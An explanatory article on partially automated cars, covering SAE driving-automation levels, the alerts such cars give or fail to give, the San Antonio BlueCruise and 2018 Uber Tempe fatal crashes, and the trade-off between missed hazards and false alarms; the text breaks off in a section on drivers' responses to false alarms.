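# Partially automated cars that rely on the driver to intervene but may not warn the driver

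## What the driver and the system each have to do

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed but relies on the driver to watch the road and deal with whatever the system misses. Engineers also call it Level 2, after a scale first issued in 2014 by SAE International, an association that writes technical standards for vehicles. When the car's sensors fall short, the system often cannot alert the driver, because it cannot warn about a hazard it has not detected.

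*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a crash in San Antonio, Texas, that shows how this goes wrong. On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 at about 75 mph using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, and a driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for the last 1,300 feet, or about twelve seconds at that speed. Another motorist had come upon the Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked or steered. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

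In October 2025, a Changan car using driver assistance hit a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, China, and a family of three died. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the car failed to detect the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds.

### Three duties

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, is the usual authority on who should have noticed the Honda. It starts with the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, except choosing the destination. Three duties matter most for telling the levels apart.

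The simplest duty is control, which means steering, accelerating and braking. The next is object and event detection and response, which means noticing something on or near the road, recognising it and responding to it. The last is fallback. Someone or something has to act when the system cannot carry on, either because a part has failed or because the car is leaving the conditions for which its maker designed the feature, such as motorways in fair weather. Fallback means either driving on by hand or bringing the car to a stable stop.

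| | Level 2, partial automation | Level 3, conditional automation | Level 4, high automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
| Detecting and responding to objects and events | Driver (the system covers a limited part) | System | System |
| Fallback | Driver | Person in the driver's seat, on request | System |
| What prompts the person to act | Their own watching | A request to intervene, or an evident fault in the vehicle | Nothing has to |

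A Level 2 system does some detecting, since it could not hold a lane or keep a distance otherwise. But SAE International accepts that there are events such a feature is "not capable of recognizing or responding to", and gives the driver the job of completing the task. The definition does not list those events. The driver has to handle whatever the system does not, and to find out what that is at any given moment, has to watch both the road and how the system is responding to it. The driver also decides whether the road and the weather are suitable for using the system. Level 3 and Level 4 features have to check that for themselves and refuse to run outside their limits.

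At Level 3 the person may stop supervising. J3016 gives the example of a feature that does all the driving in motorway traffic jams and then meets a crash scene that it cannot handle. The feature issues a request to intervene (United Nations rules call this a transition demand), and the person takes over and steers around the wreck. A Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, which gives the person time to stop what they are doing and take over. A Level 4 system does not rely on a person to take over. If something breaks, the car might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder and park. Anyone on board is a passenger and could be asleep.

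### Why Level 2 need not warn

J3016 also lists what the system must do at each level while it is on. A Level 2 system must control steering and speed and release control immediately when the driver wants it to, but it is not required to tell the driver anything. A Level 3 system must also detect when it is about to leave its design conditions or has had a failure, and in either case issue a request to intervene in good time.

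Partially automated cars may not warn the driver to intervene because the driver is supposed to know already. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from what it calls receptivity, using the example of a person who becomes aware of a fire alarm without having monitored it. Level 3 requires only receptivity from the person in the driver's seat. A driver using Level 2 features, or just adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, is required to monitor the road and the system and "not to wait for an alert". In a one-page chart for consumers, SAE International (2021) says that Level 2 users "must constantly supervise", whereas Level 3 users are told, "When the feature requests, you must drive".

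The September 2026 edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, keeps this division. Its short descriptions of the levels include "continual driver supervision" in Level 2, while at Level 3 a human has to drive "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction".

"Must" here describes what the definition of a level includes. J3016 is a set of definitions, and SAE International states that it imposes no requirements. A company whose system never asks the driver to take over breaks no rule in J3016, but it cannot properly call the system Level 3. Regulators decide separately what the law requires of each level. The manufacturer assigns the level according to how it designed the feature, not by testing the car, and the roles stay the same however badly people perform them. A driver who ignores the road is still the driver,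 and a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. The level therefore shows who should have been watching, which is useful for assigning responsibility but less useful for predicting whether anyone was.

The reasoning holds up if drivers keep watching the road, since a driver who is watching does not need a chime to learn that a car has stopped in front. But J3016 offers no evidence that people keep watching after twenty uneventful minutes in a car that steers itself. SAE International may have some doubt about this too, because it describes systems that monitor the user as a likely countermeasure to misuse, including overreliance that comes from complacency, and considers them useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3.

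### Four kinds of alert

Cars with partial automation beep and flash often, but these signals don't always include a warning about a stopped vehicle ahead. Levels 2 and 3 involve four different alerts with different triggers, and people often confuse them.

Forward collision warning is the only one of the four that concerns an obstacle. It goes off when the sensors detect something in the car's path and the software classifies it as a hazard with enough confidence. In the Mach-E, it consists of a display and a chime, and the driver cannot turn it off. It is usually paired with automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision looks imminent and the driver has not done enough. J3016 leaves both outside its levels because a warning does none of the driving and emergency braking does it only for a moment. Knowing that a car is Level 2 therefore does not tell a buyer whether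 it has a collision warning or how good that warning is. The warning also cannot alert the driver to an obstacle that the sensors missed or the software dismissed, so a driver who hears nothing cannot tell whether the road is clear or the system has failed to detect a truck.

Attention warnings respond to the driver's behaviour, not to traffic. The Mach-E gives one when the driver has looked away from the road ahead continuously for more than five seconds. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, it also gives one after 15 seconds without detecting steering input. These warnings will sound even on an empty highway. A driver who is daydreaming but facing forward will not get one, even when the car is approaching a stationary vehicle. A statement that a car "warned the driver" before a crash may therefore refer only to an attention warning, rather than a warning about the hazard ahead.

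A notice that the system has switched off describes only the state of the system, not the road ahead, and gives the driver no advance warning. In an example from SAE International, the camera for a lane-keeping feature fails. The car displays a malfunction message and stops steering at the same moment, so the driver has to take the wheel immediately. A limit that matters more for crashes like the one in San Antonio is that this notice doesn't appear when the system overlooks a stopped car, because the system has not switched off. It is still holding its lane and speed, and the display still shows that all is normal.

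Ford's system gives a milder version of this notice when it drops from hands-free driving to the mode that requires hands on the wheel. The San Antonio car showed two of these notices on its last trip, more than five minutes before the crash, and the NTSB found that the driver's hands were back on the wheel within two seconds both times. The same driver then did nothing about the Honda in roughly twelve seconds. This is only one driver on one evening, and a dashboard message is easier to obey than a dark shape on a highway is to interpret. Still, his behavior fairly illustrates what J3016 means by being receptive without monitoring.

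The request to intervene belongs to Level 3. The system issues it, while still driving, when it determines that it is reaching the limits of its design conditions or that something in it has failed. The weakness is that the system must first recognize the problem. SAE International acknowledges that a broken suspension part may trigger no request, and expects the person to feel that the car is handling wrongly. Similarly, a Level 3 system that failed to detect a stationary truck would have no basis for requesting intervention. The truck would be just as dangerous as at lower levels, but the lapse would be the system's, because it was responsible for detection and the person was entitled to look elsewhere.

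### Silent failure

A silent failure occurs when the system doesn't handle a situation and doesn't alert the driver. This definition is deliberately broader than J3016's definition of a system failure, which is a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its part. J3016 explicitly excludes temporary lapses by Level 1 and Level 2 features that come from "inherent design limitations". By that definition, a Level 2 car can drive into a stationary vehicle at full speed without a system failure.

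Ford designed the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control so that above 65 mph it does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. A cruise control that did not slow down for the Honda at 75 mph was therefore working as designed. Engineers have good reason to distinguish this from a broken radar, but the distinction makes no difference to the driver, because the car continues towards the obstacle either way. The term "silent failure" reflects the driver's point of view, so it covers faults that the software does not detect, objects that the camera never picked out, and objects that the system detected but ignored by design.

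It is unclear whether the San Antonio crash was a silent failure in the strict sense. The NTSB established that the car gave no attention warning in the last five seconds and never requested emergency braking. But the module that should have stored the forward collision warning data recorded nothing about the crash, so nobody knows whether that warning sounded.

### The safety operator

Companies developing self-driving vehicles test them on public roads with a safety operator on board, a trained person who supervises the vehicle and takes over if it errs. SAE International classifies a system by what its developer intends to build, so a Level 4 system remains Level 4 during testing, even though the operator has to supervise it as a driver supervises a Level 2 system.

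This rule is sensible enough for labelling products, but it describes the operator's job badly. During the test, the operator has the duties in the table's Level 2 column, which are to notice what the system misses and to act without waiting for a prompt. The Level 4 column describes the vehicle the company hopes to have eventually.

The owner of a partially automated car is a member of the public who turns the system on when they choose, during a trip they are making for other reasons, and who may never have opened the manual. A safety operator's job is to watch the system. Employers can select and train operators, limit their hours and check on them, whereas carmakers have far less control over their customers. These differences should make the operator more dependable than the owner.

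A Level 4 prototype may give its operator less help than a Level 2 car gives its driver. A Level 2 car will always have a driver, so its maker can design alerts for that person. A Level 4 developer is working towards a car with nobody at the wheel. The finished car will perform its own fallback, so its design does not need a request to intervene. A prototype can therefore lack a timely alert while its fallback is still unreliable. The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB found that its sensors first detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact, but the alert to the operator sounded only about 0.2 seconds before it.

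## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the missing alert

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the SUV with its own sensors and software, which it hoped would eventually drive mapped routes unsupervised. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car, in the driver's seat.

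### The last six seconds

The timings below come from the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The SUV was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the left. After the first radar detection, the classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

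| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification and predicted path | What the SUV or the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle, not in the SUV's path | No response |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | No response |
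| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, standing still | No response |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, standing still, partly in the SUV's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the SUV's path | Steering around it is no longer possible; software withholds braking for one second; no alert |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle, fully in the SUV's path | Alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
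| 0.02 | 39 | | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | Vasquez brakes |

The falling speed is misleading, because the SUV was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection and not for Herzberg.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its classification. For instance, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded the object's past positions. It therefore repeatedly lost the record of Herzberg's movement as she walked across the road.

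Uber had also programmed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. The software could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained them to expect it. By the time the software predicted that she would be fully in the SUV's path, 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds had passed.

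### Why the SUV did not brake

Volvo's XC90 comes with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. In Uber's SUVs, both worked when a person was driving and switched off when Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two technical reasons for switching them off. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not rank the two systems' commands if both called for braking.

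Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems on, in 20 versions that varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The collision warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the emergency braking 1.4 seconds before. Without help from a driver, the SUV missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. Volvo also put the upper limit for avoiding or softening such collisions at 43 mph, about the SUV's speed in the crash. But Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, restaged the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber had switched off a factory-installed warning that might have alerted Vasquez in time.

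Uber's software could do some emergency braking itself. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it worried about false alarms, which could make the SUV brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. False alarms are a real problem for any automatic braking system, but Uber's solution depended on the operator, and the software did not alert the operator when the second began.

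If braking within the limits could still prevent a crash after that second, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the SUV gently. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. This rule is difficult to defend, because it made the SUV brake least in the worst emergencies, when even a partial reduction in speed would have helped the person it was about to hit.

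The one-second delay probably did less harm on its own than the late recognition and the braking limits. At the permitted rate of increase, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from zero to the permitted maximum, and the SUV was 1.2 seconds from impact. Police calculated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Without the limits, braking at that rate would have stopped it from 43 mph in roughly 70 feet, close to the distance it had left. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the SUV might still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly.

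This left the operator as the main safeguard, and Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other sat alongside with a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision, which let it increase the number of test vehicles. Vasquez, who had started her training in the note-taker's role, switched to working alone on October 25, less than five months before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators.

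### When the alert sounded

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 describes the software's decision that emergency braking was needed and then states, "The system is not designed to alert the operator." The final report differs on this and on several other points.

| | Preliminary report, May 2018 | Final report, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds |
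| Emergency recognised | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds |
| Uber's own emergency braking | Not enabled under computer control | Possible after a one-second delay, if it could prevent the crash within set limits |
| Alert to the operator | System "not designed to alert" | None at 1.2 seconds; a sound at 0.2 seconds |
| Lighting | Herzberg crossed where streetlights did not shine directly | Streetlights lit her path well enough for the operator to see her |
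| Operator's phone | She said that neither of her phones was in use | Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip |

The final report makes clear that an alert sounded, as designed, when action suppression ended with the SUV still heading for Herzberg. The *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same NTSB investigation, gives the same timing and explains that the sound indicated the start of a controlled slowdown. It therefore wasn't a warning about a person in the road, although Herzberg's presence there was the reason for it.

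The system could alert the operator in other situations. On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, it signalled that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took manual control three seconds later. Like the driver in San Antonio, she responded promptly to a notice about the state of the system.

The sentence in the preliminary report is accurate if it refers only to the moment when the software recognised the emergency, since the design gave no alert then, but it is wrong as a description of the whole system. MIT Technology Review took it to describe the whole system and reported that Uber had "failed to create a way to alert the human operator to hit the brakes". Fortune (2018) reported that Volvo's emergency braking was off because Uber wanted to avoid "erratic behavior", but Uber had given that reason for restricting its own software's braking.

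The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for Vasquez or anyone else to stop the car. It did not make her look up, since the video shows her eyes returning to the road about a second before the impact. She probably turned the wheel because she saw Herzberg. Because an alert did sound, the crash was not strictly a silent failure, but Vasquez got no warning while she could still act, just as in a silent failure.

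### Where the operator was looking

A camera facing the driver's seat recorded the whole trip. The NTSB found that Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the SUV was moving. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during her first lap of the route. In the last three minutes or so, she looked down 23 times. The final look began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

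Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, that her company phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had been attending to Uber's tablet on the dashboard. Part of this account is contradicted by the video, which shows her taking a phone from a backpack before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. The tablet's records show no input from her in the last 19 minutes, so she wasn't using it to log anything, though she may have been looking at it. The most damaging evidence is the streaming companies' records, which show that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. Those records can't prove that she was watching at any given moment, but together with the video they make her account hard to believe.

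ABC15 reported that she also said she had not seen Herzberg, who "came out of nowhere". It may well have seemed that way to her, because she was looking down until the last second.

### Would an attentive operator have prevented the death?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the SUV was finishing a curve and coming out from under an overpass, and drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane in that situation. But 3.9 seconds before impact, the road straightened and Herzberg was entering the lane next to the SUV's, 243 feet ahead. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking.

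That estimate depends on whether she was visible. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was much better than the SUV's video suggests. In the video, she appears only about two seconds before impact. In a police test, an officer driving the same SUV could see another officer, who wore dark clothing and held a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The driver was going 5 mph and knew that someone would be there, so the test shows that a person was visible at that distance, but not that a driver going 44 mph would have noticed one.

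Another difficulty is that the estimate is for a driver, and Vasquez was supervising an automated system. A driver who sees someone in the road brakes, but a safety operator first has to judge whether the software is about to respond, and Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An operator who had often seen the SUV handle similar situations might well have waited a moment longer. But two to four seconds leaves room for some hesitation, and Uber told its operators to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. An operator who was watching the road would more likely than not have saved Herzberg's life.

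### What Uber had reason to expect

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. By regulation, the agency's investigations do not assign blame, so "probable cause" is not a finding of legal fault.

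Uber's disciplinary records are the best evidence that it could have foreseen the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. There were probably more cases, because supervisors rarely checked the videos from the driver-facing cameras, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

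Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' work would be.

Vasquez may have chosen to look away rather than drifted off. She knew the rule about phones, and she put hers on the console before the drive started. The NTSB called her 26.5-second look down a deliberate distraction, but it also described her prolonged inattention as a typical effect of complacency. Both descriptions could be right if her confidence in the system had grown over earlier trips. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, gave this as the explanation in a statement attached to the report.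 His explanation is plausible, but the records of one trip can't confirm it. It also seems unlikely that she would have streamed a show for 40 minutes with a colleague in the next seat.

The design had a limited backstop, because Uber's software could brake by itself in less severe emergencies. But when the software misclassified a pedestrian while the operator was looking down, there was no other safeguard. Uber had turned off Volvo's emergency braking, removed the second operator and installed nothing to warn an operator who looked away. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, but Uber had little reason to assume that its operators would always be attentive.

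### Changes at Uber and the prosecution

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed much of what failed in Tempe, according to the NTSB:

- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on during automated driving. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority.
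- Uber abolished action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it could only soften a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast.
- The software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- Two operators rode in each vehicle. A new camera system sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
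- Uber set up a separate safety department and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

The technical obstacles to keeping Volvo's systems on had therefore taken about nine months to solve. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped action suppression, but this was at speeds of up to 25 mph, which is little evidence of how the software would behave at 45 mph. Uber also simulated the crash with newer software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied closely.

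Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. They said she had been streaming a television show on her phone, according to FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanor if she completed probation, according to ABC15.

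## Why a hazard ahead may trigger no warning

A partially automated car may give no warning of a hazard for any of three reasons. Its sensors and software may fail to detect the object. They may detect something, but with too little confidence for the car to act. Or the engineers may have programmed the car not to respond to objects of that kind.

The driver gets no warning in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. A car that cannot detect a truck needs better sensors, or better software for interpreting their data. If the software has detected the truck but rated it as doubtful, the maker could lower the confidence required for a warning, though this would cause more false alarms. If the maker has set the car not to respond to stationary trucks, better sensors won't help until the maker changes that rule.

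A single crash can involve more than one of these. In Tempe, late recognition and action suppression both delayed the response. In San Antonio, the cruise control did not respond to the stopped Honda because Ford had programmed it not to at that speed. The emergency braking had no such restriction, but it did not act either.

### Why a warning depends on detection

The software in a car like the Mach-E turns raw sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed, a category and a measure of confidence. Forward collision warning uses this list to estimate the time to collision with each object in the car's path, which is the number of seconds until impact if speed and path do not change. A car doing 75 mph covers 110 feet per second, so a stopped car 300 feet ahead is 2.7 seconds away. The chime sounds when the time is short enough and the confidence is high enough.

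If the object is never added to the list, the software has nothing to calculate, and a second alert that used the same list would not help.

A car can sometimes detect bad conditions, such as low sun blinding the camera, and engineers are working on systems that predict their own failures from these signs. An alert of this kind could prompt the driver to take more care, but it could not warn of a specific hazard like a truck ahead.

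### What radar and cameras miss

The Mach-E senses the road ahead with a mid-range radar in the centre of the front bumper, short-range radars at the corners and a camera at the top of the windshield.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. The delay gives the distance to an object, and a shift in frequency gives the speed at which it is approaching or receding. Radar is very good at picking out moving traffic, because its speed differs from that of objects fixed to the ground. But a stopped car approaches at the same speed as the signs, barriers and bridges around it, so the software has to rely on position to tell them apart.

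Car radar often locates objects imprecisely. If a radar can separate two objects only when they are at least three degrees apart, then at 500 feet they must be about 26 feet apart, which is more than the width of two highway lanes. An echo could then come from a car in the lane or a sign beside it. Many car radars also measure height poorly, so a bridge over the road can resemble an obstacle on it. The NTSB lists false detections caused by overpasses and bridge abutments among radar's main limitations. Because of these false detections, it says, manufacturers may design cars to delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected.

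A camera can distinguish a car from a bridge by its appearance. Its software has learned from many images what the back of a car looks like, and can estimate distance from the object's size and place in the picture. At night the picture loses colour, texture and often the outline of the car. It may show only a pair of tail lights, or nothing at all until the headlights reach the car. Even in good light, a car six feet wide fills only about 0.7 degrees of the view at 500 feet, and a stopped car looks much like a moving one except that its image grows faster. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a deeper investigation of Ford's system in January 2025. Its opening summary, *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), lists poor illumination as one of the system's limits.

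Combining radar and camera data, known as sensor fusion, makes up for some of these weaknesses. If the radar detects something stationary 400 feet ahead and the camera detects the back of a car in the same place, a real obstruction is more likely than if only one sensor had detected it. But the maker has to choose how much agreement to require. Suppose that each sensor catches 95 percent of real obstructions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless objects, and that their errors are unrelated. If either sensor can trigger a response, the car catches nearly every obstruction but also responds to about 2 percent of harmless objects. If both sensors must detect the object, the car responds to only 1 harmless object in 10,000 but misses about one real obstruction in ten. A stopped car on a dark highway is hard for both sensors to detect, so the miss rate there would probably be higher.

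Ford requires high confidence from the combined sensor data before the Mach-E brakes in an emergency. The collision warning requires less, and for a moving object the radar alone can be enough. The threshold for braking is higher because needless hard braking at 70 mph could cause a crash with the car behind, while a needless chime is only irritating. Even the lower threshold for warnings did not help in a second fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia in March 2024, when a Mach-E ran into stopped cars and two people died. The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help the driver, and never requested emergency braking.

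### Ford's 65 mph rule

Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to respond to some objects. The NTSB found that above 65 mph it does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, even when they have detected it. This usually includes a broken-down car, because it has already stopped by the time it comes into range. A car that brakes to a halt while the radar is tracking it is exempt from the rule, since its earlier movement shows that it isn't a sign or a bridge.

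NHTSA gives the threshold as 62 mph (100 km/h) instead of 65. The discrepancy makes no difference to a car travelling at 75 mph.

Ford's reason was phantom braking, which is braking when there is no real hazard. It told the NTSB that the software can misidentify signs, overpasses and bridge abutments as stationary vehicles, and that it was concerned about the effect of sudden braking on surrounding traffic. It also said that the system is more likely to choose the wrong target at long range, which matters more at high speed. Slowing gently to a stop, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 220 feet from 45 mph and about 615 feet from 75 mph. At the higher speed, the cruise control therefore has to start braking when the stopped car still gives only a faint radar echo and looks tiny in the camera image.

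The reason is sound, because a cruise control that braked for bridges would be dangerous and few people would use it. But the rule removes early, gentle braking at the speeds where late braking is least likely to be enough. The car then has to rely on the collision warning and emergency braking. Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect the current generation of radar and camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake, given factors such as high speed, darkness and other vehicles manoeuvring nearby. So in conditions like those in San Antonio, Ford did not expect either cruise control or emergency braking to slow the car.

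| | Forward collision warning | Automatic emergency braking | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Display and chime | Hard braking | Gradual slowing |
| Confidence needed | Lower than for braking | High, from radar and camera combined | Enough to treat the object as a hazard |
| Stationary vehicles | Can respond up to the car's top speed | Can respond up to the car's top speed | No response above 65 mph |
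| Missing from the owner's manual | Any specific limit on responding to stationary vehicles | Any specific limit on responding to stationary vehicles | The 65 mph rule |

An owner who read the manual carefully would not have learned most of this. Ford warned in it that the collision systems have limited ability to detect "vehicles at night without tail lights", and that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system". But Ford did not explain that the cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles above a certain speed. It also stated that the collision warning and emergency braking detect vehicles, moving or stationary, at any speed above 3 mph. The NTSB called the information on emergency braking "somewhat conflicting", which seems to understate the problem. A reader could fairly conclude that a car travelling at 75 mph would brake for a stopped vehicle, though perhaps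 less reliably in the dark.

Complaints to Ford and NHTSA suggest that many owners expected the car to slow down. NHTSA collected 32 crash reports and 2,004 reports without a crash, covering the Mach-E and other Ford models with similar systems. Not all of them involved stationary vehicles, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them. But NHTSA identified a trend of drivers reporting that the cruise control had failed to detect or respond to a stopped or slow-moving vehicle. These drivers often said they hadn't expected the lack of braking, and that they had to brake hard or the car's emergency system had to intervene. Besides the two fatal crashes, NHTSA found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Two of the four involved models with Ford's hands-on system, so the problem is not limited to hands-free driving.

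A sentence in the manual might not have saved anyone in San Antonio, where the driver was looking at the navigation screen, but other owners who read it would have known when they most needed to watch the road.

### When a warning is worth giving

Any warning system has to trade missed hazards against false alarms. Signal detection theory, a mathematical framework for making decisions from noisy evidence, gives a rule for where to set the threshold for a warning. Hansman's MIT lecture notes, *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, cover the theory and the design of alerts.

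If the car warns and there is no hazard, the result is the cost of a false alarm. If it does not warn and there is a hazard, the result is the cost of a miss. Warning is the better choice when the probability of a hazard, given the evidence, multiplied by the cost of a miss is greater than the probability of no hazard multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with how common hazards were to begin with, turns this into a threshold. The car should warn when:

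P(evidence, if there is a hazard) / P(evidence, if there is none) > (P(no hazard) × cost of a false alarm) / (P(hazard) × cost of a miss)

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often this evidence appears when there is a hazard than when there isn't. The right-hand side is the threshold, which is very high when real obstructions are rare, but a large penalty for a miss lowers it. The rule assumes that correct warnings and correct silences carry no penalty.

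The numbers in this example do not come from any real car. Suppose that 1 in every 100,000 stationary objects the sensors pick up is a real obstruction, and the rest are harmless objects such as signs, bridges and parked cars. The system flags 99 percent of the real obstructions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless objects. Out of 10 million objects, it flags 99 of the 100 real obstructions and about 10,000 harmless objects. About 1 in 100 flagged objects is therefore a real obstruction, although the system classifies about 99.9 percent of all objects correctly.

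Catching the last real obstruction would barely change the proportion of alarms that are true. For half of the alarms to be true, the system could flag only about 99 harmless objects out of the 10 million, a false-positive rate of about 0.001 percent, which is a hundred times lower than in the example.

Long before hands-free driving went on sale, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that only a small proportion of alarms would point to a real collision, because collisions are so rare. They thought this would be true even of the sensitive alarms engineers had developed, which had high detection rates and low false-alarm rates.

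A warning can be justified even if most flags are false alarms. In the example, the system is 990 times as likely to flag a real obstruction as a harmless object, but harmless objects outnumber obstructions by about 100,000 to 1. By the rule, acting on a flag is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 101 times as much harm as a false alarm. A chime should easily meet that threshold, since a needless chime does so little harm compared with hitting a stopped car at highway speed. Hard braking might not. If needless braking in traffic did one-fiftieth as much harm as a miss, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed about 2,000, but it is only 990. The same evidence can therefore justify a chime without justifying emergency braking, and Ford set up the Mach-E broadly in this way.

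The timing of a warning involves a similar compromise. Jones points out in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier warning gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but is also more likely to be unnecessary. The sensors may be wrong, or the situation may resolve itself, for example if the car ahead turns off the road.

### How drivers respond after false alarms

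False alarms irritate drivers and may also teach them to ignore later alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested for this effect in a driving simulator with 64 people aged 20 to 35. Each person drove for about 27 minutes at 35 mph and met 17 staged events. Twelve were harmless, such as a parked car straightening up in its space. The other five required the driver to brake or steer to avoid a collision.

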